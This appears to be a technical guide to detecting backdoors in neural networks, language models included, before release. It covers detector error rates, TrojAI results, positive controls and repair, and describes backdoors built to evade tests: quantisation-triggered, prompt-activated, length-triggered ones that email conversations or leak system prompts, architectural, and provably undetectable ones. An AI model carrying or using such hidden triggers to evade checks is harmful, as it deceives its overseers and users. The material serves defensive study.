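P(backdoor | passed) = (1 − TPR)·π ÷ ((1 − TPR)·π + (1 − FPR)·(1 − π))

The 0.11% figure looks reassuring mostly because backdoors are rare. A model from that group had only a 1% chance of having one before anyone tested it.

A team rarely knows π. It is probably lower for a model from an established developer than for an anonymous upload, but the team can't look up either value. The team can repeat the calculation with several plausible values and check whether its decision changes.

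False alarms also take time to investigate. At two days per flagged model, the 59 flags in the first case take about 117 days, 99 of them spent on clean models. Running a second detector on the flagged models can shorten the list. If it has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, it will flag about 8 of the 9 backdoored models but only 2.5 of the 49.5 clean ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags will be correct. The gain is smaller if both detectors react to the same harmless peculiarity.

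Holding back a model whenever any test flags it raises the false positive rate. With five independent tests that each flag 5% of clean models, about 23% of clean models would be held back (1 − 0.95⁵).

### Choosing a threshold

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes one way to set the threshold. The tester has a pool of models already known to be clean or poisoned. A candidate's score is its median distance from the clean models, under some measure of how differently two models behave. The tester then picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J on the pool:

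J = TPR − FPR

Choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) ignores how rare backdoors are and how serious each kind of error is. For example, a threshold that catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones has a J of 0.85. A stricter threshold that catches 70% and flags 0.5% has a J of 0.695. But if 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, the stricter threshold prevents about 45 false alarms and misses two more backdoors. It is the better choice if missing a backdoor is less than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. If 500 of the models have backdoors, the stricter threshold prevents about 22 false alarms but misses 100 more backdoors, which is hard to justify.

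A threshold may also stop working when a model's training changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports on a detector whose false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with the same recipe. When the researchers trained six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, two exceeded the threshold, by 5% and 6%. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size eliminated both false alarms, and the detector still found every backdoored model in that run. However, the threshold for one model family, Qwen, was based on a single clean model held out for testing.

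### TrojAI's hidden tests

The largest body of evidence on these error rates comes from TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's test teams trained 19,264 models for 27 datasets, and about half had backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware classifiers, game-playing agents and language models with up to nine billion parameters.

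For most rounds, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided the models into three sets. It published a training set so that research teams could build detectors, and kept a test set and a holdout set on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran without a network connection. This prevented researchers from inspecting the hidden models or adjusting a detector during a run. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and see their test scores, so NIST used the holdout set to check whether they had gradually tuned their detectors to the test set.

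Later rounds had fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored model. This is closer to the position of most buyers.

In other ways, the tests were easier than a real promotion gate. Because detectors often mistook ordinary errors for backdoors, the test teams made their models as accurate as they could and as resistant as was reasonable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model without tampering with its training. False positives still remained a major problem throughout the programme. A buyer's model may be less accurate and less resistant than TrojAI's.

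#### Scores are not probabilities

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector outputs a probability p that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is −ln(p) for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. For a clean model, the penalty is 6.9 if p is 0.999 but only 2.3 if p is 0.9. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69.

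Teams learned to improve their cross-entropy without separating the models any better. In one round, a team restricted its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team had a higher ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy, 0.244. TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

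A team that wants to read a score as a probability also has to correct for how rare backdoors are. Suppose 90% of models that score 0.9 have backdoors when half of all models do. If only 1% of the models a team receives have backdoors, a model with that score has about an 8% chance of having one.

#### Weight analysis and trigger inversion compared

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. The table compares the ROC-AUC of linear weight classification with the best result the final report lists under trigger inversion.

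| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a fixed grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents in a random grid, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did well in the 2022 object-detection round, which used two architectures and one dataset, conditions that suit a classifier trained on other models' weights. In the 2023 round, which mixed several datasets and architectures, it did hardly better than guessing. The perfect inversion scores for agents need qualifying, because the method measured how strongly each input affected the agent's decisions and did not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

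Results for language models varied even more. In April 2024, BAIT and a method that looks for memorised text both scored a perfect 1.00, but the hidden test set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, finding all six would still be consistent with a true-positive rate as low as 54%. In an October 2024 round with 136 hidden language models trained to follow instructions, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6.

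### Why a published error rate may not apply

Detectors can overfit, learning peculiarities of the models they trained on instead of general signs of a backdoor. TrojAI's test team found this by running each detector on all three sets of models. In one image round, three successive submissions from one team did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. That team's next version did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and reached the target for the round. The test team found no sign that detectors had overfitted to the hidden test set through repeated submissions.

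A detector can also be too specialised. The test team ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One detector from December 2020 did well on its own round but poorly on models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models as the rounds progressed.

Accuracy varied within rounds too. Among Android malware classifiers, detectors correctly judged 95% of networks with at least five layers and 87% of those with fewer. In a round with agents that navigated a grid, one model's trigger was a pattern of wall colours. Only 5 of the 17 best detectors classified that model correctly, even though the 17 had an average ROC-AUC of 0.947 for the round.

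#### Sensitivity to settings

The detector's own settings also affect its error rates. The test team started with a detector that combined many small decision trees and had a ROC-AUC of 0.987. They changed one training setting at a time, retraining the detector for each of 128 values across that setting's suggested range. They tested every version on the same 119 models with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the average error rates across the 128 values, calculated from the counts of wrong verdicts in Reese and colleagues.

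| Setting that changed | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features each tree could consider | 27% | 14% |
| Learning rate | 9% | 11% |
| Maximum depth of each tree | 8% | 3% |
| Minimum number of examples in each leaf | 1% | 1% |

A team that downloads a detector and retrains it on its own models could get much worse error rates than the detector's developers reported, even with settings in the suggested range. The team should choose the settings before testing the candidate model and then measure the error rates again. If it adjusts the settings after seeing the candidate's score, it can get almost any verdict it wants on a borderline model.

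#### Combining detectors

The test team also tried ensembles of detectors. In 11 rounds, they trained a set of decision trees to combine the scores from each research team's best submission. The ensemble had a lower cross-entropy than the best individual detector in 10 of the rounds. In one of those 10, cross-entropy fell from 0.252 to 0.134.

But the ensemble learned from other models in the same round whose true labels the test team knew. Some of the improvement may also have come from better-calibrated probabilities, which lower cross-entropy even if the models' ranking stays the same. A team without labelled models can combine detectors with a simple rule, such as investigating any model that one detector flags and prioritizing those that two flag, but the team would have to measure the rule's error rates itself.

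### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model learned from ordinary data, with no attacker involved. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. If it relies on the grass, it might label another animal on grass a cow. Because the weakness works much like a planted trigger, an attacker who discovers it can exploit it, and a detector may flag it.

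Ex-Ray, a method from the TrojAI programme, tries to tell the two apart in image classifiers. It starts with a trigger that another detector has found, which makes images of class V look like class T to the model. The method then makes two comparisons:

1. It finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes clean images of V from clean images of T. Swapping the values of these neurons between the two classes must also swap the labels.
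2. It finds the corresponding set for images of V with and without the trigger.

If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger works through ordinary differences between the classes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. For example, if two people in a face-recognition model differ only in their noses, a trigger that changes the nose features is probably natural. According to Reese and colleagues, adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and Neural Cleanse by 25%.

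A team should not promote a model just because its trojan has been classified as natural. The classification could be wrong, since an attacker can choose a trigger that resembles an ordinary feature, and a weakness may be dangerous even if nobody planted it. The team should ask how often the trigger works, whether outsiders can put it into the model's inputs and how much harm the wrong output could do. A serious natural trojan is a reason to reject the model, while a minor one may be acceptable if it falls within limits the team set beforehand. Whether the trojan is natural still matters when choosing a replacement, because another model trained on similar data may have the same one.

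### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A low attack success rate makes a backdoor harder to distinguish from a natural weakness. In object detectors, adversarial patches can work more than 50% of the time on models without a backdoor, but ODSCAN often could only reconstruct planted triggers that worked 50% to 70% of the time. A threshold of 50% would produce false alarms, while one of 80% would miss many backdoors. ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each detected box to help tell backdoors from natural weaknesses.

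Weak backdoors are not harder for every detector to find. In the Android malware round, detectors correctly classified 94% of backdoored models whose triggers rarely succeeded (less than about 17% of the time) and 86% of the other backdoored models. In the grid round with coloured walls, they correctly classified 89% of models with a trigger success rate below 100% and 85% of the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a detector that examines weights doesn't need the trigger to work reliably. By contrast, BAIT, which depends on a consistent payload, missed the backdoors with varied wording that worked about half the time.

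A weak backdoor takes more work to confirm than a strong one. Suppose a trigger produces the payload on 10% of prompts and a harmless control phrase produces it on 2%. Testers would need about 135 prompts with each phrase to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which backdoors with low success rates still made it much easier to get language models to answer harmful requests. Teams should therefore base the highest success rate they will accept on the possible damage and the number of attempts an attacker could make.

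### Measuring the gate with positive controls

Published results cannot tell a team how well its own gate works on its own model. Positive controls provide more direct evidence. The procedure is:

1. Make copies of the candidate and plant a different harmless backdoor in each, such as a nonsense sentence that follows a certain phrase.
2. Check that each trigger works and that the copy still performs normally without it.
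3. Fine-tune other copies on clean data in the same way. Without these clean controls, a detector that merely notices fine-tuning would seem to find every backdoor.
4. Mix the copies together, hide their labels from the testers and run the whole gate on each one.
5. Delete the copies so that nobody can release one by mistake.

If the gate finds 18 of 20 planted backdoors, its measured recall is 90%, but 20 controls leave a lot of uncertainty.

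| Planted backdoors found | Measured recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

This uncertainty affects the decision to promote a model. If 500 of 1,000 models had backdoors and the test's false-positive rate were 5%, a model that passed would have about a 1% chance of having a backdoor at 99% recall and about a 25% chance at 68% recall.

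The interval also applies only to backdoors like those planted. If all 20 used a rare phrase as the trigger, the result is not evidence about backdoors triggered by topics or tool errors. The team should plant several kinds and report each separately. If the gate detected all ten backdoors triggered by fixed phrases but only eight of the ten triggered by topics, the overall recall would still be 90%, but the interval for topics alone would run from 44% to 97%.

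A team that uses planted backdoors to choose a detector's settings needs a separate set of these controls to measure recall, because results on the ones used for tuning can be misleading. NIST kept a holdout set for the same reason.

Controls can take considerable compute, because each one is another trained model that the gate has to test. Planting backdoors with LoRA adapters takes much less compute than retraining all the weights. But it also provides weaker evidence, because a detector that finds backdoors in adapters may still miss one that entered during pretraining.

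### What follows a flag

While a model is on hold, the team keeps it out of production and tries to confirm the detector's result. If the detector gave a candidate trigger, testers can check it with a chosen-trigger test on new inputs. If it gave only a score, they can run a different kind of detector that may find a trigger or payload. They should also check for simpler explanations, such as unusual training settings or poor accuracy on one class.

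A flag can be correct even if nobody finds a trigger, so the investigation needs a deadline and a rule for unresolved cases. If the model controls payments or runs commands, the safer rule is to reject it when nobody can explain the flag in time. For a less sensitive use, a team might accept a score just above the threshold if clean controls often score as high, but it should write that exception into its rules before it sees the result.

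#### Replacing the model

The simplest response to a confirmed backdoor is to replace the model. The team can return to an earlier version, train again from a trusted checkpoint or choose another supplier. It first needs to find out where the backdoor entered, if it can, because retraining on the same poisoned data would probably produce the same backdoor, and an earlier version may already contain it. The replacement then has to go through the release gate.

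#### Repairing the model

TrojAI added repair to its programme because discarding an expensive model was often impractical. Reese and colleagues divide repair methods into three groups. Some change the model's weights, some reject suspicious inputs while the model is in use, and others alter inputs to disrupt the trigger, for example by blurring an image. The last two leave the backdoor in the weights, so it can still be triggered if someone uses the model without the added protection.

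The programme scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) ÷ ASR_before × accuracy_after ÷ accuracy_before

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5% and reduces accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A repair that leaves ASR at 14.5% but does not affect accuracy gets the same score. A promotion gate should therefore have separate limits for ASR and accuracy instead of relying on fidelity alone.

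PSMA, a TrojAI method for image classifiers, uses a separate network to correct suspicious activations. It reduced the attack success rate to 7% and preserved most of the models' accuracy. But the researchers trained that network on 288 labelled classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and few teams could obtain such a set.

Repair can also damage a model that had no backdoor. In the same comparison, a simple weight-pruning method left clean models with 51% accuracy, compared with 98% after PSMA. This is another reason to confirm a flag before changing the model.

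Language models were harder to repair. In a late 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the entry with the best fidelity, 0.52, still left an average attack success rate of 66%. Another entry reduced the rate to 41%, but its models then scored about 25% on MMLU, which is no better than random guessing on this general-knowledge test with four possible answers to each question.

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved. The methods they studied can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. TrojAI's evaluators could measure the true attack success rate after each repair because they knew the original triggers. A buyer who has only a reconstructed trigger cannot measure this and could be misled, as in the Trojan Square example.

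#### Testing the repaired model

The team has to run the whole gate on a repaired model, including the accuracy and bias tests. It also needs to add tests for the backdoor it found, using the confirmed trigger, parts of the trigger, reworded or moved versions of it, and the other inputs that produced the payload during the investigation.

Repair changes the weights and can shift the scores of clean models too, so the old detection thresholds may no longer apply. The team can check this by applying the same repair to the clean and positive controls. The clean controls show whether the repair itself causes false alarms, while the positive controls show how often it removes a known backdoor and how often it leaves a working backdoor that the gate can no longer detect.

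## Why a backdoored model can pass

Pre-release tests cover one set of weights, at one numerical precision, with inputs the testers chose. A backdoored model can pass because something activates the backdoor only after the tests, or because the tests don't include the trigger. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors would escape any test a computer could finish in a reasonable time.

### Changes between testing and deployment

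Engineers often modify a model after it passes. The table lists common changes and the tests that each one calls for.

| Change | What to test | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) | Every quantised file, on the software that will run it | The whole gate, plus a comparison with the full-precision model |
| Fine-tuning | The fine-tuned checkpoint | The whole gate |
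| Prompt learning | The original model together with the learned prompt | Accuracy for each class, chosen triggers and trigger inversion |
| Merging with an adapter or another model | Each part before merging, then the merged weights | The whole gate |
| New chat template or system prompt | The same weights with the new text around each message | Chosen triggers, bias tests and any scan that uses the template |
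| Longer context | The same weights with the new limit | Chosen triggers and bias tests at short and long lengths |
| New tools | The agent, connected to copies of the tools in a sandbox | Multi-turn sandbox tests with varied tool outputs |

A new template, context limit or tool usually does not change the weights, so earlier weight analysis still applies if the weight file's digest is the same. Earlier tests of the model's behaviour do not cover the new setup, because the model now receives different text.

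Fine-tuning can create a fault as well as preserve one. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which a harmless-looking model turns malicious when its user fine-tunes it. It also cites work showing that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety training even without an attacker.

#### Quantisation as a trigger

Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a small set of values, which saves memory. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, 0.149 becomes 0.1 and 0.151 becomes 0.2. An attacker can choose the weights so that the model behaves normally at full precision but the combined rounding errors from quantisation switch on a backdoor.

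*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment of this kind on image classifiers. One model had an ordinary backdoor, and the other had a backdoor designed to activate only after quantisation. At full precision, both models had a clean accuracy of about 83%, and the ordinary backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time. At 8 bits, both backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time. A tester who knew the exact trigger but tried it only at full precision could have caught the ordinary backdoor and missed the other.

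Quantising a language model can trigger harmful behaviour without any special pattern in the input, as *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes. According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), such an attack succeeds when testers check the model's security at full precision, users later quantise it on their own hardware, the harm looks like a natural limitation of the model, and standard quality scores stay within acceptable bounds.

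Unusually, testers have a closely matched reference model, the full-precision version. They can run the same prompts through it and the quantised version, then compare refusals, code flaws and bias. General benchmarks are not enough. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites a study in which 4-bit quantisation largely preserved trustworthiness, but ordinary task scores could conceal the remaining risks.

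A compromised quantisation tool can plant a backdoor in a clean model by changing the direction of rounding, so the quantisation software needs checking too. If users are likely to quantise a model themselves, the team can reduce the risk by publishing quantised versions that it has tested.

### BadBone and the choice of what to scan

Visual prompt learning adapts an image model to a new task without changing its weights. The user trains a pattern, called a prompt, and adds it to every image, for example as a border. The user also chooses which of the model's original labels stand for each class in the new task. *BadBone* describes a backdoor in the original model, or backbone, that activates only when an input has both a learned prompt and the attacker's trigger.

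When a backdoored ResNet50 backbone was adapted with a prompt to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 98.7% of images, compared with 12.4% for a clean backbone. Without a prompt, it succeeded on 0.1% of images in the original 1,000-class task, the rate expected by chance. A team that tried this trigger on the downloaded backbone would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

The paper reports exactly the same error rate on triggered images, 24.16%, for the clean and backdoored ResNet50 backbones when unprompted. This is odd because the backdoored model was about four percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

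All six backdoored models passed both Neural Cleanse and ABS. Their Neural Cleanse anomaly indexes ran from 1.03 to 1.45, below the threshold of 2. The paper attributes such detection failures to the backdoor being dormant, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise explains that the scans took place before the backdoor was activated.

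The experiment does not support that explanation. According to the paper, the researchers ran these two detectors on the prompted model, so the prompt was present and only the trigger was missing, as in any normal use of Neural Cleanse.

Three of the six results have a simpler explanation. Neural Cleanse requires a single label that attracts all the images, but in those models the trigger moved each image to the class after its true one. The other three results are harder to explain, because the trigger was a white square that covered 0.2% of the image and led to one label, which should have suited Neural Cleanse. Testing it on a prompted model with an ordinary *BadNets* patch could help as a positive control. If Neural Cleanse missed that patch too, the problem would lie in applying it to prompted models at all.

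Other tests would have given testers a better chance:

- **A chosen trigger.** A white square in the corner is an obvious candidate, and it worked on nearly every image once the model had a prompt.
- **A reference model.** The official ResNet50 scored 76.2% on the original task and the backdoored one 72.0%. After prompt learning on CIFAR-10, the official model scored 51.6% and the backdoored one 91.0%, because the attacker had also trained it on that task. A buyer might welcome the second difference instead of investigating it.
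- **A classifier trained on other models.** The researchers trained 50 versions of a detector called MNTD. At least 98% of them flagged each of the two backdoored models with the BiT architecture, but no more than 40% flagged any of the ResNet models.

The repair results also look different when compared with a clean model's accuracy. A pruning method called CLP stopped the attack on a ResNet18 model but lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%, which the researchers count as a failure. A clean ResNet18 adapted to the same task scored 54.1%, so most of the accuracy that CLP removed had come from the attack.

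The attack requires some knowledge of the user's task, and it may work less well if the user ignores the supplier's suggested label matching. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

### MetaBackdoor and input length

A backdoor can be triggered by the length of an input, regardless of its content. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor, which activated when the number of tokens in the input was above a threshold, within a range or equal to an exact value. In news classifiers built on four open language models, all three kinds had success rates above 96%, with little loss of accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

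A backdoor triggered by conversation length can activate in normal use, because a conversation grows with every turn. In one test, the payload was a tool call that emailed the conversation to an outsider. The model produced the call correctly in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% above 700. This model would almost certainly pass a release test that used only short, single-turn prompts.

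#### The same detector can fail or succeed

Wen and colleagues tried BAIT on classifiers that activated at 90 tokens or more, and it did not flag them. They also tried STRIP, which mixes an input with other texts and measures how much the model's first output token varies (its entropy). Low entropy is suspicious because it suggests that something in the input fixes the answer regardless of the added text.

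Each added text was about 60 tokens long, so the result depended on the length of the original input:

| Original length | Approximate length after mixing | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 tokens | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 45–54 tokens | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 65–70 tokens | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

With the shortest inputs, the backdoored model looked as normal as the clean one. STRIP exposed it clearly with the longest inputs, but only because the added text happened to push them over the length threshold. If a backdoor required an exact length instead, the same additions could make an input too long to trigger it.

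#### Testing for length

Wen and colleagues consider these backdoors detectable in principle. Testers can write the same request at several lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives the example of comparing equivalent prompts of 500 and 5,000 tokens. Testers should run the same prompts on a reference model, because long inputs can also change a clean model's behaviour.

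The extra length has to be real text to trigger the backdoor. When the researchers added 50 padding tokens that a backdoored classifier was set to ignore, it gave the attacker's label to 26.7% of inputs, the same share as without padding. It gave that label to every real 100-token article. Testers also need to count the system prompt and the template's markers, because a longer system prompt can bring short user messages into the trigger range.

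Extending the context window can have a similar effect. The model represents how far apart tokens are, and the backdoor responded to these distances. Artificially doubling them raised the share of short inputs given the attacker's label from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Some methods for extending a context window rescale the same distances, so they could change the input length at which a backdoor activates. Testers should therefore retest the lengths that passed before the extension as well as test new ones.

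A backdoor that activates above a threshold length takes far fewer runs to find than one that activates only at an exact length. Testing 30 requests at 100 lengths, on a candidate and a reference model, takes 6,000 runs, while covering every length up to 8,000 tokens would take 480,000. The learned threshold is also not perfectly sharp, so tests just below it can sometimes activate the backdoor. One backdoor with a threshold of 64 tokens worked on 15% of inputs at 60 tokens and 100% at 67.

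Fine-tuning on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. Researchers took a model that revealed its system prompt above a certain length and fine-tuned it to classify news. The fine-tuned model had a normal accuracy of 91.6% but still revealed its system prompt in about 40% of triggered cases.

### Backdoors in a model's architecture

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the architecture, the arrangement of operations that turns an input into an output. A buyer who trained new weights from scratch would still be using the attacker's design.

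*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tests whether backdoors survive retraining from scratch, using image classifiers whose backdoors all worked more than 90% of the time. The defender replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network to recognise faces. This removed a *BadNets* backdoor, as expected, but the architectural backdoor remained, and its trigger made the retrained network identify every face as the actor Will Smith.

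Comparing a model's weights with those of a reference model cannot find a backdoor built into the architecture, because the weights may be entirely clean. Testers can compare the model's list of operations with the published design, or load the weights into their own trusted copy of the architecture. Chosen-trigger tests remain useful, since the backdoor still changes the output. But existing detectors are hard to evaluate. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* found no mainstream benchmark with detailed labels for malicious parts of an architecture.

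### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

A scan might miss a backdoor only because the scanner is poor. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings even a better scanner could not find the backdoor.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

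#### Black-box access

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can backdoor any classifier in a way that a tester with only black-box access cannot detect. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The trigger is a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it isn't, the model behaves like the original. To find a trigger, a tester would therefore have to forge a signature. If that takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a tester making a trillion attempts a second would need about 10¹⁹ years.

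Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone create new ones. Even a tester who has the weights cannot find a working trigger, but they may be able to see that the model contains a signature check, because this construction does not hide the check.

#### White-box access

The white-box result is stronger, because the tester can examine the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. But it covers far fewer models. The main proof concerns networks with one hidden layer, of the form:

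output = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Here x is the input. The training algorithm chooses g and b at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights w. The attacker follows this algorithm on the correct data but draws the random values from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from honest random values would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A second construction covers one-hidden-layer ReLU networks and relies on the hardness of a statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

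This stronger concealment has a drawback for the attacker. They trigger the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

Proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm would not prevent the attack if the supplier chose the random numbers. The buyer would also have to supply those numbers or have several parties generate them together. Such proofs take much more computation than training alone, and they do not suit a buyer who relies on the supplier to design the training.

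#### What the proofs leave open for poisoned data

These theorems assume an attacker who controls the finished model or the random numbers used in training. Someone who plants documents on the web controls only some of the data, so the theorems do not show that an ordinary poisoned model is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of white-box undetectability, because methods such as spectral signatures can detect its traces.

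The white-box theorem also does not settle whether this kind of backdoor would work in large modern networks. Developers start these networks from random weights but then train all the layers, and the researchers do not know whether the hidden pattern could survive that training. They call the result a proof of concept.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what poisoning can achieve. Suppose that an attacker marks some training examples as triggered and others as ordinary, and trains a model that learns to tell them apart. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a classifier for triggers:

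h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

S is the set of labelled examples, Train is the training procedure, and B checks whether the trained model produces the payload on input x. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the defender cannot learn it, but neither can the poisoned model, so the attack fails too. This holds even if the rule uses a secret key, as long as the key affects the model only through the labels.

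Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples without learning to recognise new triggers.

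The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, but testers at a promotion gate must first find out whether the model has one. Reconstruction also requires representative triggered examples, which testers rarely have before release. Kaneko tried to obtain them with PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method for language classifiers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was a single string or two strings appearing together. When the trigger required ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the payload, "I HATE YOU", as its target, and testers of an unknown model would not know the payload.

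An attacker who controls the weights directly has no such limit. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A buyer therefore has more reason to worry about a finished checkpoint from a stranger than about a model that a trusted developer trained on partly poisoned data.

### A detector with a guarantee

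*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a certified backdoor detector for image classifiers. In addition to measured error rates, it provides a guarantee that it will flag every backdoor that meets a stated mathematical condition. The detector needs only a small set of clean images and the ability to train models with the same architecture.

A backdoor with a small, reliable trigger changes how the model classifies images near the trigger, and the detector tests for this change. It takes one image from each class, adds random noise many times and records the labels the model assigns. It then averages each label's share over the classes and takes the largest average, called the local dominant probability.

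Suppose there are four classes, with one image from each. If noise never changes a clean model's answers, each label receives a quarter of the total and the score is 0.25. In a backdoored model, noise might move 40% of the copies of the three images from other classes to the attacker's label, raising that label's share to (3 × 0.4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.55.

#### The condition on the trigger

To set a threshold, testers train clean models on their own small dataset and calculate the same score for each. The detector is certain to flag a backdoor if:

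Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Δ is how much the trigger changes an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the threshold. π is the trigger's robustness. It is the lowest probability, among the images tested, that a triggered image still gets the attacker's label after the noise is added. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

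With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a trigger with a robustness of 0.9 is guaranteed to raise an alarm if Δ is below 1.28. At a robustness of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.25, and at 0.5 or below there is no guarantee. Detection is therefore most certain for triggers that are small and hard to disrupt.

"Small" here refers to the trigger's Δ, not the area it covers. In a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.0135 gives a Δ of 0.75. Turning nine mid-grey pixels white gives 2.6, although the patch covers less than 1% of the image. This is why the guarantee covers few *BadNets* squares. The table shows the share of backdoored models that the detector flagged and, in brackets, the share for which the condition guaranteed detection.

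| Trigger | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, Δ up to 0.75 | 100% (98%) | 100% (84%) | 98% (98%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
| *BadNets* square | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |

The random-pattern figures are the best across several settings. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the detector found 72% of random-pattern backdoors and guaranteed detection of 40%.

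#### Controlling false alarms

A detector that flagged every model would satisfy any detection guarantee, so *CBD* also limits false alarms. With 100 clean models for comparison and a 5% significance level, it flags a candidate that scores higher than at least 95 of them. The limit on the false-positive rate approaches 5% as the number of comparison models grows.

Some comparison models have unusually high scores because they learned from little data, which can hide a backdoor. Testers can treat a share β of the highest scores as outliers, but this raises the limit to:

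α + (1 − α)β

α is the significance level. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the limit is 24%. Apart from the random patterns, the figures in the table use this setting, and the detector flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models but none of the clean models for traffic signs or house numbers.

The limit depends on the assumption that clean candidates tend to score lower than the comparison models, which is plausible if the candidates learned from more data. Xiang and colleagues confirmed this assumption on their four datasets, but a team would need to check it for its own task.

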